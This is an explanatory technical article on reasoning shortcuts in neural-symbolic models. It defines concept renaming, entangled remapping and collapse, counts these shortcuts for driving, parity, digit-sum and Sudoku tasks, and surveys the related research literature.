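# Concept renaming and concept collapse in neural-symbolic models

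## What is a reasoning shortcut?

A neural-symbolic model (often written "neuro-symbolic") combines a neural network with logical rules. The network turns raw data, such as a photograph, into a short list of named concepts, and the rules derive the answer from that list. A reasoning shortcut occurs when such a model gives the right answers from the wrong concepts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) notes that the error does no visible harm during training and appears only in later tasks that reuse the concepts.

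The network is the concept extractor. For each input, it outputs a concept vector, which holds one value for every concept on the list. In a driving task, one value might indicate whether the image contains a red light (1 or 0), and another whether it contains a pedestrian. Usually the extractor gives a probability for each value. The rules are a function from concept vectors to answers. A person normally writes them in advance, and training does not change them. Because the extractor and the rules are separate, a user can look up which concepts led to a decision, and an engineer can reuse the extractor with different rules for another task.

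The model is trained on examples, each of which normally pairs an input with the right answer, such as a dashcam image with the word "stop". Annotating every concept in every image would cost far more, so most projects don't do it. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) provided what became the standard illustration. It trained a model on pairs of images of handwritten digits, labelling each pair with the sum of its two digits and writing the rule for addition into the program. The individual images had no labels, so the network had to learn what a 3 looks like from the sums alone. *DeepProbLog* describes the digit network's output as a "latent representation", an internal quantity without labels of its own.

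Training of this kind compares the model's answer with the right answer and adjusts the network until the two agree. It never compares the concept named "red light" with actual red lights. A programmer wrote that name into the rules, and only the training on answers pushes the network to use the concept for red lights.

### Pedestrians and red lights

The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti et al., 2026) explains the problem with a simplified driving task. The inputs are dashcam images, and the rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light and may go otherwise.

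Suppose the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2 for some image. If the model treats the two as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. When the right answer is "stop", training pushes this probability closer to 1, and raising the probability of either concept has that effect. This is true whether the image shows a red light, a pedestrian or both.

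The rule's truth table shows the extent of this freedom. Below, the first faulty model swaps the two concepts, and the second outputs "red light" for any input that requires a stop. Each pair of numbers gives the model's values for red light and pedestrian, in that order.

| Red light in the image | Pedestrian in the image | Right answer | Model that swaps the concepts | Its answer | Model that merges the concepts | Its answer |
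|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | go | (0, 0) | go | (0, 0) | go |
| 0 | 1 | stop | (1, 0) | stop | (1, 0) | stop |
| 1 | 0 | stop | (0, 1) | stop | (1, 0) | stop |
| 1 | 1 | stop | (1, 1) | stop | (1, 0) | stop |

Both faulty models answer correctly in all four rows, which cover every possible case. More images would only repeat these cases, and perfectly clean labels would not help, because the labels already match the faulty models' outputs. Testing the models on new images from the same task would not reveal the faults either. Both models answer as accurately as one that has learned both concepts properly, so training does not favor the correct model.

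### The formal definition

Let g be the true concept vector of an input. For example, an image with no red light and a pedestrian has g = (0, 1). With three more definitions, we can state exactly what has gone wrong.

The rules, written β, map a concept vector to an answer, for example β(0, 1) = stop. The remapping, written α, maps an input's true concept vector g to the concept vector that the trained extractor outputs. The remapping describes the extractor's behavior and is not a component of the model. If the model has learned every concept as intended, α is the identity, so α(g) = g for every g. In the model that swaps red lights and pedestrians, α(0, 1) = (1, 0). The support is the set of true concept vectors that occur in the training data.

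A remapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it is not the identity and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support.

For every combination of concepts that occurs in training, the rules derive the same answer from the model's concepts as from the true ones.

One can count the shortcuts of a small task by going through all possible remappings of its concept vectors, since the number of vectors is finite. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula. The driving task has four concept vectors and hence 4⁴ = 256 possible remappings. A remapping that preserves the answers must send (0, 0) to itself, because no other vector gives "go", but it may send each of the three "stop" vectors to any of the three. That leaves 3³ = 27 remappings. One is the identity and the other 26 are shortcuts, even though the task has only two concepts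 and the data are complete.

Incomplete training data allows more reasoning shortcuts. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues give the example of digit addition with only two training pairs of images, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that processes each image separately can learn the digits correctly, but it can equally well read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, because 3 + 6 is also 9 and 1 + 4 is also 5. Adding the pair 2 + 4 = 6 would rule out this reading, because the model would answer 7. The condition in the definition has to hold only on the support, so it is easier to satisfy when the support is smaller. For the same reason, the definition also covers a model that gets every concept right on the combinations in its training data and makes mistakes only on other combinations.

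Theoretical work on shortcuts usually assumes that each input has one true concept vector, which a good enough network could recover from the input. A scrawl that might be a 4 or a 9 violates this assumption. The theory also assumes that each concept vector has exactly one right answer, as every pair of digits has exactly one sum. It takes the given rules to be correct and, unless it says otherwise, the network to be flexible enough to learn any remapping. Except for the network's flexibility, these assumptions make the task easier by ruling out ambiguous images, contradictory labels and mistaken rules, but the 26 shortcuts of the driving task remain.

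### Why the choice of method does not help

One might hope that a better way of connecting the network to the rules would get rid of the problem. Research on shortcuts has concentrated on four approaches:

- Probabilistic layers, of which DeepProbLog is the best known, add up the probabilities of all concept vectors from which the rules derive an answer, and take the total as the probability of that answer.
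- The Semantic Loss uses the rules as a penalty during training, which grows as the extractor puts more probability on concept vectors that contradict the right answer, while a neural network predicts the answer itself.
- Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and train the extractor to make the rules as true as possible.
- Abductive learning works backwards from the right answer: it looks for the concept vector closest to the network's current output that would yield this answer, and trains the network on that vector as if a person had annotated it.

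When an extractor outputs a single concept vector with certainty and the rules derive the right answer from it, a probabilistic layer gives that answer a probability of 1. The Semantic Loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is zero. The fuzzy degree of truth is 1, because fuzzy logic agrees with ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1. In abductive learning, the closest acceptable concept vector is the network's own output, so training reinforces it. Each approach gives the best possible score, and none of these calculations involves the true concepts.

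A shortcut is deterministic if α sends each true concept vector to one definite output. All four approaches share these shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues proved this in 2023 for DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, and the overview states it for any method whose rules behave like ordinary logic when the concepts are certain.

The approaches can differ when the extractor spreads its probability over several possibilities. Suppose it splits it evenly between "only a red light" and "only a pedestrian". Both require a stop, so a probabilistic layer that can represent this either-or gives "stop" a probability of 1. The fuzzy "or" in Logic Tensor Networks combines two degrees of truth a and b as a + b − ab, which gives 0.75 here. The split is therefore optimal for the first method but not for the second. The choice of method can change which of these mixed solutions are optimal,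 but it doesn't remove the deterministic shortcuts.

The existence of shortcuts does not show that training finds them. To test this, Marconato and colleagues used two tasks with exhaustive training data: the parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd) and the sum of two handwritten digits. For each of three methods, they trained models from different random starting points until they had 30 with near-perfect answers, then inspected the concepts those models had learned. On the parity task, every model had learned a shortcut. On the digit sums, the share was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. The networks in these tests were free to mix the concepts together. When they were forced to handle each concept separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks, so these rates apply to unrestricted networks and are not general.

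In another experiment by the same group, DeepProbLog was trained on real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs here from 0 to 100, was 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts.

### History of the idea

Reasoning shortcuts are a new term for part of an older concern. Philosophers and computer scientists have long discussed the symbol grounding problem, which is the question of how a symbol inside a system becomes connected to the things it stands for. This question became practical for neural-symbolic models once researchers began to train them on answers alone.

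The overview names DeepProbLog as one of the first works in which shortcuts appeared, but the concept results that Manhaeve and colleagues report in the 2018 paper are good. In a game with a coin and coloured balls, for instance, they trained two networks only on whether the player had won, and both learned to classify the coins and the colours correctly. The paper did clearly contribute the set-up in which later authors studied shortcuts.

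SATNet, a neural-network layer that learns logical rules from examples, failed more plainly. Its developers had reported that it solved 63.2% of test Sudoku puzzles from images of the digits. In 2020 Chang, Flokas and colleagues, in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the original code let the labels of individual digits leak into training. When they closed the leak, accuracy fell to 0% and the digit network never did better than chance. This failure was a forerunner of reasoning shortcuts but not one in the strict sense, because the answers were wrong too and SATNet had to learn its rules as well as its concepts. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, later restored full accuracy without the leaked labels by adding a preliminary training stage.

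Marconato and several co-authors introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" in a 2023 paper on continual learning, where a model has to master a series of tasks one after another. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* formally defined it the same year as a way of assigning concepts that reaches the best possible training score without matching the true concepts. The definition excludes wrong solutions that score below the best because better training or more examples can in principle remove them, and the term was meant for wrong solutions that remain despite both.

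The literature was already large and scattered when the overview appeared, as a preprint in October 2025 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026. The definition above, in terms of α and β, comes from the overview. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), Takemura and colleagues treat reasoning shortcuts as a constraint problem and ask whether the rules and the data allow exactly one valid assignment of concepts or several.

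In the overview, Marconato and colleagues argue that shortcuts do not make neural-symbolic models unusable. A model with a shortcut can be as accurate on its original task as a sound model, and methods that guarantee compliance with the rules still do so. Shortcuts do harm the model's explanations and its reuse in other tasks, such as driving an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights. This leaves open whether all shortcuts do the same damage. Of the two faulty models in the table above, one distinguishes pedestrians from red lights but swaps their names, while the other does not distinguish them.

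## When has a model renamed its concepts, and when has it collapsed them?

A reasoning shortcut is a collapse if its remapping α sends two different concept vectors to the same output, as in the model that outputs "red light" for every stop. If α sends every vector to a different output, the shortcut is either a renaming, which treats each concept separately, or an entangled remapping, which mixes several concepts. The model that swaps pedestrians and red lights has renamed its concepts.

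### The three definitions

Suppose that an input has k concepts, so that its true concept vector is g = (g₁, …, gₖ). In a renaming, each output concept is a copy of one true concept, possibly under a different name or with different labels for its values. The i-th output then has the form

α(g)ᵢ = ψᵢ(g_π(i)),

where π is a permutation of the concepts and ψᵢ is a one-to-one function between values. In the driving model that swaps its concepts, π exchanges red light and pedestrian, while ψ₁ and ψ₂ change nothing. A model that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 leaves the concepts in place and changes only their values. The identity also fits the formula, but by definition it is not a shortcut.

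Two concepts can swap only if they have the same number of values. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* lists three shapes and two materials among the default settings for CLE4EVR, a benchmark with images of simple objects. A model therefore cannot output the three shapes under the name "material" without merging two of them.

In a collapse, α(g) = α(g′) for two different vectors g and g′, so someone who sees only the model's concepts cannot tell which of the two was in the image.

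An entangled remapping is one-to-one, like a renaming, but it does not fit the formula above because at least one output depends on several true concepts.

Every shortcut with definite outputs belongs to exactly one of these kinds, and the kind determines how one could recover the true concepts. After a renaming, one only needs to match each output with the right name and values. After an entangled remapping, one needs a table that translates whole concept vectors. No table can undo a collapse, because at least one output would need two translations.

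### How the literature uses the words

The formula for renaming comes from Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They study models that learn the rules together with the concepts. The concepts in such a model have no names in advance, so a person has to work out after training what each one represents. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept a model as correct if its concepts are a renaming of the true ones and its learned rules reverse the renaming before they derive the answer. If a person supplies the rules and they stay fixed, the same concept extractor would be faulty, because only the identity mapping counts as correct.

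In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues show that an extractor whose output preserves enough information to reconstruct the input must satisfy the opposite of the collapse condition: α(g) ≠ α(g′) for all different g and g′ in the support. Neither paper divides shortcuts into three kinds, but the division follows from their definitions. Entangled remappings are the one-to-one maps that are not renamings.

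Other papers use the similar term "relabeling" in different senses. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) applies it to any α that leaves the answers unchanged. All 26 shortcuts of the driving task are relabelings in this sense, including those that merge concepts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* uses the term more narrowly, for a permutation of a concept's values that never moves a concept to another position, so the swap of pedestrians and red lights does not qualify.

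"Collapse" causes similar confusion. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes its collapse score as a measure of how far the learned concepts "mix" the true ones, but the formula only counts outputs the model never uses. An entangled remapping uses every output, so its score is zero, although it mixes concepts in the ordinary sense. "Disentangled" also has two meanings. In the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues, it means that each output depends only on the true concept of the same name, which still allows the output to merge values of that concept. Bortolotti and colleagues require a one-to-one relationship but allow the concepts to swap places.

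Some papers leave collapse out of their counts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* gives the example of a network that reads the digits 0 to 3, where the readings of 0 and 3 must add up to 3 and so must the readings of 1 and 2. The paper counts eight valid mappings, all of them one-to-one. Allowing collapse adds eight more, such as reading both 0 and 1 as 0 and both 2 and 3 as 3. The paper deliberately omits these because it treats one-to-one shortcuts as the harder case, though its algorithm can also search for the others. Readers who compare counts from different papers need to know which mappings each count includes.

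### The driving task

The driving task has 27 remappings that always give the right answer. This section's breakdown of them by kind is calculated from the definitions, not taken from a published result. The table shows one example of each kind of shortcut. Each pair gives the model's values for red light and pedestrian, in that order.

| Red light in the image | Pedestrian in the image | Renaming | Entangled remapping | Collapse |
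|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the entangled example, the "red light" output is always correct. The "pedestrian" output is 1 when the image contains a red light or a pedestrian but not both. The outputs still contain all the information, because a pedestrian is present exactly when they differ. But neither name fits the second output. It matches the presence of a pedestrian in two of the four cases and that of a red light in two, which is no better than guessing.

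In the collapsed model, the "red light" output is again correct, but the "pedestrian" output is 1 only if there is a pedestrian and no red light, so the model gives the same outputs for a red light alone and for a red light with a pedestrian. It loses less information than the earlier model that merged all three reasons to stop, but it couldn't be used to check whether anyone is crossing at a red light.

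A one-to-one map keeps (0, 0) fixed and permutes the three "stop" vectors, which it can do in 3! = 6 ways. Each of these six maps outputs two different properties of an image, in some order, from a list of three: it shows a red light, it shows a pedestrian, or it shows exactly one of the two. The identity and the swap output the first two properties. The other four maps include "exactly one of the two" and are entangled.

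The remaining 27 − 6 = 21 maps are collapses. Three of them send all three "stop" vectors to the same output, and the other 18 merge two "stop" vectors and keep the third apart.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to these differences. If all four cases in the table are equally common, the collapse gets 7 of the 8 concept values right, the entangled remapping 6 and the renaming 4. The collapse scores highest even though it has permanently lost a distinction, and the renaming scores lowest even though it would be the easiest to correct.

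### Parity

The proportions depend on the rules. In the parity task with two bits, (0, 0) and (1, 1) give one answer, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the other. A correct remapping can send each vector to either of the two vectors with the same answer, which makes 2² × 2² = 16 maps. Marconato and colleagues give this number in their overview and write out two of the shortcuts. One flips both bits and is therefore a renaming. The other sends (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 0), and (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (0, 1). This is a collapse, in which the first output is always 0 and the second is the parity. The network computes the answer and encodes it in the second concept, which the rule then returns unchanged.

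Only 2! × 2! = 4 of the 16 maps are one-to-one, and all four act concept by concept: the identity, the swap of the two bits, the flip of both bits, and the swap combined with the flip. In the last map, the first output is the opposite of the second bit and the second output is the opposite of the first bit, so it is not entangled, even though it exchanges (0, 0) with (1, 1) and leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0) unchanged. Two-bit parity therefore has three renamings, twelve collapses and no entangled remappings.

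This changes with a third bit. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, counted 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 correct maps for three-bit parity, since each answer belongs to four concept vectors, and found that 4! × 4! = 576 of these are one-to-one. They did not count how many act concept by concept. Three bits can be reordered in 3! = 6 ways. Bits can also be flipped, but only an even number of them, because an odd number would change the parity. This allows four choices, which are to flip none or to flip one of the three pairs. There are therefore 6 × 4 = 24 such maps, including the identity.

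The other 552 one-to-one maps are entangled. Some are wrong only rarely. For example, one map swaps (0, 0, 0) with (0, 1, 1) and gets the other six vectors right. It preserves the parity and loses no information, but the second output depends on all three bits, so renaming that output or relabeling its values would not correct it.

| Task | Correct remappings | Identity | Renamings | Entangled remappings | Collapses |
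|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, two concepts | 27 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 21 |
| Parity, two bits | 16 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Parity, three bits | 65,536 | 1 | 23 | 552 | 64,960 |

Collapses make up about three quarters of the maps in the two smaller tasks and 99% in three-bit parity. These shares are not probabilities of collapse, because training does not choose among the maps at random. Even when collapse is ruled out, a model can get more than the names wrong. In three-bit parity, entangled one-to-one shortcuts outnumber renamings 24 to 1.

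### Models that spread their probability

The counts include only deterministic remappings. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues define α(g) for an extractor that outputs probabilities as the average of its outputs over all inputs whose true vector is g. This makes α(g) a probability distribution over concept vectors.

For probabilistic methods such as DeepProbLog, every such distribution that reaches the best training score is a weighted mixture of deterministic solutions. Marconato and colleagues stated this result in 2023 and added, in a longer paper that year, that it can fail if a concept vector has more than one right answer. A task with two or more deterministic solutions has infinitely many mixtures of them.

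A natural way to extend the definition is to call it a collapse whenever α(g) and α(g′) are the same distribution. Under this definition, a mixture can collapse concepts even if none of its parts does. In the driving task, for example, the identity and the swap both distinguish an image with only a pedestrian from one with only a red light. If each has a weight of one half, their mixture gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of one half each for both images. With a weight of 0.7 on the identity and 0.3 on the swap, the distributions differ, and the most probable output is correct in every case.

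The reverse can also happen. Let one map merge "red light only" with "both", as in the table above, and let another merge "red light only" with "pedestrian only" and leave everything else unchanged. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the mixture gives these probabilities:

| True vector | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

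All three rows are different, so a program that reads the probabilities could still identify the true vector. If it keeps only the most probable output, it gets (1, 0) in both of the last two rows and can't tell them apart. Whether this model has collapsed its concepts therefore depends on how much of the model's output the next program uses.

A collapse of this kind can be desirable. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, a model should spread its probability evenly over all concept vectors that the training data cannot tell apart. In the driving task, it would give each of the three "stop" vectors a probability of one third, whichever is true. This is a total collapse by the definition above, since all reasons to stop produce the same output. But unlike the model that always outputs "red light", this one shows that it cannot identify the reason.

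Many extractors cannot produce such a distribution, because they treat the concepts as independent. To match it, they would have to give "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 2/3 each. The probability that neither is present would then be 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so "stop" would no longer be certain. The same paper concludes that a model with independent concepts puts all its probability on a single vector, which is slightly too strong for the driving task. Such a model can give a red light a probability of 1 and a pedestrian a probability of 1/2. This divides its probability between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and "stop" is still certain.

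### One concept with two outputs

Because α is an average over images, two quite different extractors can have the same α. Suppose that half of the images for every concept vector were taken at night, and that an extractor identifies pedestrians and red lights correctly by day but swaps them at night. It is certain about each image, and the final predictions are all correct. Averaged over day and night, images with only a pedestrian give (0, 1) half of the time and (1, 0) half of the time. An extractor that assigns probability one half to each of these vectors on every such image has the same α.

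This is an example of splitting, where one true concept vector has several outputs and a feature outside the list of concepts, such as the lighting or a person's handwriting, determines which one the extractor gives. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that many extractors can share one probabilistic α, while a deterministic α corresponds to only one extractor on the training inputs. The count of 27 therefore leaves out every extractor that splits a concept. An extractor with independent concepts can also learn the day-and-night rule, because it never has to divide its probability between outputs for a single image.

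For someone who sees only its concept outputs, the day-and-night model has collapsed pedestrians and red lights, because each output can mean either one. Someone who also knows the time of day can undo the error completely by swapping the two names back at night and leaving them unchanged by day.

Splitting does not always cause a collapse. Suppose the training images never show a pedestrian and a red light together. An extractor could then output (0, 1) for pedestrians by day, (1, 1) for pedestrians at night and (1, 0) for red lights. The first two outputs both mean "pedestrian", and no output has two meanings within the training data. This is possible only because one of the four vectors never occurs in the training data. If all four occurred and one were split across two outputs, only two outputs would remain for the other three vectors, so some output would have to represent two vectors.

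### Combinations missing from the training data

With the same incomplete data, an extractor may also get all three combinations it has seen right but output (1, 0) when a pedestrian and a red light appear together. This remapping is the identity on the support but a collapse on the full set of combinations, because (1, 0) and (1, 1) now have the same output.

Published definitions treat this case differently. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* applies the condition α(g) ≠ α(g′) only to the support, so this extractor passes. Under the overview's definition, it still has a reasoning shortcut, and Marconato and colleagues explain this shortcut as a failure to generalize to new combinations of familiar concepts. The clearest description is that the map is one-to-one on the support but a collapse on the full set.

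Such maps are common in this small example. With three combinations in the training data, (0, 0) must map to itself, "pedestrian only" and "red light only" have three possible outputs each, and the missing combination can have any of the four. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 remappings that fit the data. Twelve of them merge concepts on the support, and six are one-to-one everywhere. The other 18, half of the total, keep the training combinations distinct and collapse only on the missing one. Six of these 18 map a pedestrian at a red light to (0, 0), so the car drives on.

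### Whole vectors and single values

A model can also collapse the values of a single concept. Bortolotti and colleagues use a task in which the model sees two handwritten digits and decides whether their sum is odd. The model can replace every even digit with 0 and every odd digit with 1 and still get every answer right. This remapping handles each digit separately, but it is not a renaming, because five digits become 0 and the other five become 1. The model then uses only two of the ten digit values and four of the hundred possible pairs.

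A model that merges two values of one concept wherever they occur also merges the whole vectors that differ only in those values. But a model can merge whole vectors without merging the values of any single concept. In the collapse from the driving table, the model never outputs (1, 1), one of the four possible vectors, yet "red light" and "pedestrian" each take both of their values, 0 and 1. Checking one concept at a time would therefore miss the collapse, and only a check of whole vectors would find the unused one. An unused vector proves a collapse only if the data cover all combinations, since even a perfect extractor never outputs a combination that is absent from the data.

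## Which tasks allow renaming, and which allow collapse?

A task allows a collapse if its rules give two concept vectors the same answer and the extractor can merge them. It allows a renaming if concepts, or the labels of their values, can be swapped without changing any answer. Some tasks meet only one of these conditions. For example, checking a filled Sudoku board allows any renaming of the digits, but a network that reads one digit at a time cannot merge any two of them.

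### Two proofs

Let α be a shortcut that merges two concept vectors g and g′ from the support, so that α(g) = α(g′). A shortcut preserves the answer for every vector in the support. Therefore

β(g) = β(α(g)) = β(α(g′)) = β(g′),

and the two vectors have the same answer. A collapse within the training data removes only distinctions that the training task never uses. The proof also limits how far a collapse can go, because the model needs at least one concept vector for each answer. A model that adds two digits must output at least 19 different pairs, one for each sum from 0 to 18, while the driving model can manage with two vectors.

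The proof is about whole vectors, not single concepts. The driving task uses the concept "pedestrian", since a pedestrian on an otherwise clear road turns "go" into "stop". But when the light is red, the answer is "stop" with or without a pedestrian, so a model can merge "red light only" with "red light and pedestrian".

Let α be a one-to-one shortcut, and let the support contain every concept vector. Then α permutes the finite set of concept vectors, and β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g. The inverse of α also preserves the answers, as does applying two such maps in sequence. A symmetry of the rules is a reversible map that preserves their answers. With full support, the one-to-one shortcuts are exactly the symmetries other than the identity, and the renamings are those that treat each concept separately. A collapse is not a symmetry because it is not reversible.

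Rules can have symmetries without allowing any renaming. Suppose a task has two concepts, a traffic light (red, yellow or green) and a pedestrian (present or absent). The car stops for a red light or a pedestrian, slows down for yellow if the road is clear, and drives on for green if the road is clear. The two concepts cannot be swapped, because one has three values and the other has two. Only "yellow, absent" means "slow down" and only "green, absent" means "drive on", so yellow, green and absent must keep their labels. Red and present must then keep theirs too, because no other labels are left. The other four vectors all mean "stop", so an extractor that can mix the concepts may permute or merge these vectors. It has 4⁴ = 256 correct maps: the identity, 23 entangled remappings and 232 collapses.

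### Counting the maps of an unrestricted extractor

Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that the number of correct deterministic maps, including the identity, is

Σ over α in A of 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support}.

Here A is the set of remappings that the extractor can produce, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the rules, the support and the architecture. Extra terms in the training objective can rule out more remappings.

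If the extractor is unrestricted and the support is full, one can count the correct maps without listing them. Concept vectors with the same answer form a group, and a map is correct if it sends every vector to a vector in the same group. In a group of M vectors, each vector has M possible outputs, independent of the others, which gives Mᴹ maps. If the map must be one-to-one, the first vector has M possible outputs, the second has M − 1, and so on, which gives M! maps. Multiplying each count over all groups gives the totals for the task.

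| Vectors with the same answer (M) | Correct maps (Mᴹ) | One-to-one maps (M!) | One-to-one share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| 4 | 256 | 24 | 9.4% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 120 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,628,800 | 0.036% |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0000023% |

Adding one vector to a group of M multiplies the one-to-one share by (M/(M + 1))ᴹ. This factor is 1/2 for M = 1 and falls towards 1/e (about 0.37) as M grows, so every additional vector at least halves the share.

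Real tasks have large groups of concept combinations that share an answer. In digit addition, one pair gives the sum 0, two give the sum 1, and so on up to ten pairs for the sum 9, after which the groups shrink again. An unrestricted extractor has about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ correct maps for this task, of which about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ are one-to-one. The driving benchmark has 21 concepts, one of which follows from the others. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* goes through all 1,048,576 combinations of the remaining 20 and finds that 812,250 have the same answer, to stop and not turn. For this group alone, the fraction of correct maps that are one-to-one is below 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

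With full support and an unrestricted extractor, a task allows either both one-to-one shortcuts and collapses, or neither. If any two vectors have the same answer, the extractor can swap or merge them; otherwise it can only learn the identity. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues show that even unlimited data would not rule out the shortcuts. Tasks differ more clearly when the architecture restricts the extractor.

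### One extractor for every object

The most common limit is a shared extractor, which applies a single function a to each object in the input, such as each digit image, and turns the true values (v₁, …, vₙ) into (a(v₁), …, a(vₙ)). If a is one-to-one and not the identity, it renames the values in the same way at every position. If a is not one-to-one, it collapses values. Because a shared extractor cannot move information from one object to another, entangled remappings cannot occur when each object has only one concept.

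Suppose that a merges two values u and v, and that the support is full. Let w stand for the values of all the other objects. Then

β(u, w) = β(a(u), a(w)) = β(a(v), a(w)) = β(v, w).

Replacing a u with a v therefore never changes the answer, whatever the other objects are and wherever the u stands. Conversely, if u and v are interchangeable in this sense, the extractor can read every u as v and leave the other values alone. Each replacement preserves the answer, so all of them together do too.

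With full support, any task that lets a shared extractor collapse two values also lets it rename them, because interchangeable values can have their labels swapped. Some tasks allow renaming but not collapse, such as the first of the three below.

**Checking a Sudoku board.** The input is a board of 81 digit images, and the output is whether the board is valid, meaning that every row, column and 3 × 3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Validity depends only on which digits are equal, so all 9! = 362,880 permutations of the digits preserve the answer. One valid board in the training data is enough to rule out every collapse, because each row contains all nine digits, and a network that merged two of them would find a repeated digit and reject the board.

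This depends on the shared extractor. An unrestricted extractor could look at the whole board and output the same valid board for every valid input. The type of answer also matters. In the visual Sudoku puzzles on which Chang and colleagues tested SATNet, the model had to fill in blank cells, and the labels gave the missing digits. A model that had renamed its digits would fill in the wrong ones, so these labels give information about the names that the answer "valid" does not.

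**The parity of the sum of two digits.** The task is to determine whether the sum of two digits is even or odd. Since every pair occurs in training, the map a must either preserve the parity of all ten digits or flip it for all of them. Either way, each digit has five possible outputs, which makes 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 maps. A one-to-one map permutes the five even digits and the five odd digits, and may also exchange the two sets. This gives 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800 maps, or 0.15% of the total. Digits of the same parity are interchangeable and can collapse, but an even digit can never merge with an odd one.

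When the answer is the full sum of the digits, a pair of equal digits gives a(u) + a(u) = u + u, so a(u) = u for every digit. Of the 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ maps that an unrestricted extractor could learn, only the identity remains. Marconato and colleagues use this argument to explain why shortcuts disappeared from their digit sums when the same network processed each digit.

| Task with a shared extractor and full support | Correct maps | One-to-one, including the identity | Collapses |
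|---|---|---|---|
| Is the filled Sudoku board valid? | 362,880 | 362,880 | 0 |
| Is the sum of two digits even? | 19,531,250 | 28,800 | 19,502,450 |
| What is the sum of two digits? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### The test with equal objects

The argument for the full sum works for any rules under which M copies of one value never give the same answer as M copies of another, where M is the number of objects in an input. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) call this condition M-unambiguity in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*. If training includes inputs made of M copies of a single value, for every value, a shared extractor has to learn the identity mapping.

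The product of two digits passes the test because the squares 0, 1, 4, …, 81 are all different. The parity of a sum fails because doubling any digit gives an even number, and the Sudoku check fails because 81 copies of a digit are never a valid board. For the parity of single bits, the result depends on the number of bits. Three zeros and three ones have different parities, so a shared extractor must learn the bits correctly. Two zeros and two ones both have even parity, and the extractor can flip every bit without changing an answer. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* reports that 11 of 20 models trained on a two-bit task of this kind learned the flipped version.

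A task can fail the condition without having a shortcut. One example is deciding whether the first of two digits is smaller than the second. All pairs of equal digits have the answer "no", so the task fails the condition. But if every pair occurs in training, the mapping a must preserve the order of all ten digits, and only the identity does that. The condition matters when nobody can guarantee which combinations will occur in training. If all the training images showed sevens, a network could read each of them as a 3 and still answer "no" correctly every time.

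### What symmetries reveal

Checking that no two values can swap labels is not enough to rule out renaming. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* calls rules "discriminative" if such a swap never turns one valid one-to-one map into another. Rules must be discriminative for the identity to be the only valid map, but the paper gives a counterexample to show that this condition is not sufficient.

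In the counterexample, a network reads three symbols whose true values are 0, 1 and 2. The rules require each symbol after the first to be one step after the previous one, on a three-hour clock where 0 follows 2. The correct reading (0, 1, 2) satisfies the rules. Swapping 0 and 1 gives (1, 0, 2), which breaks them because 0 does not follow 1, and the other swaps fail too. But (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are valid because they shift all three values by the same amount. The same three ways of assigning values to symbols remain even if the task asks for the difference between two values on this clock and training covers all nine pairs, so missing data is not the cause. None of the three gives two symbols the same value.

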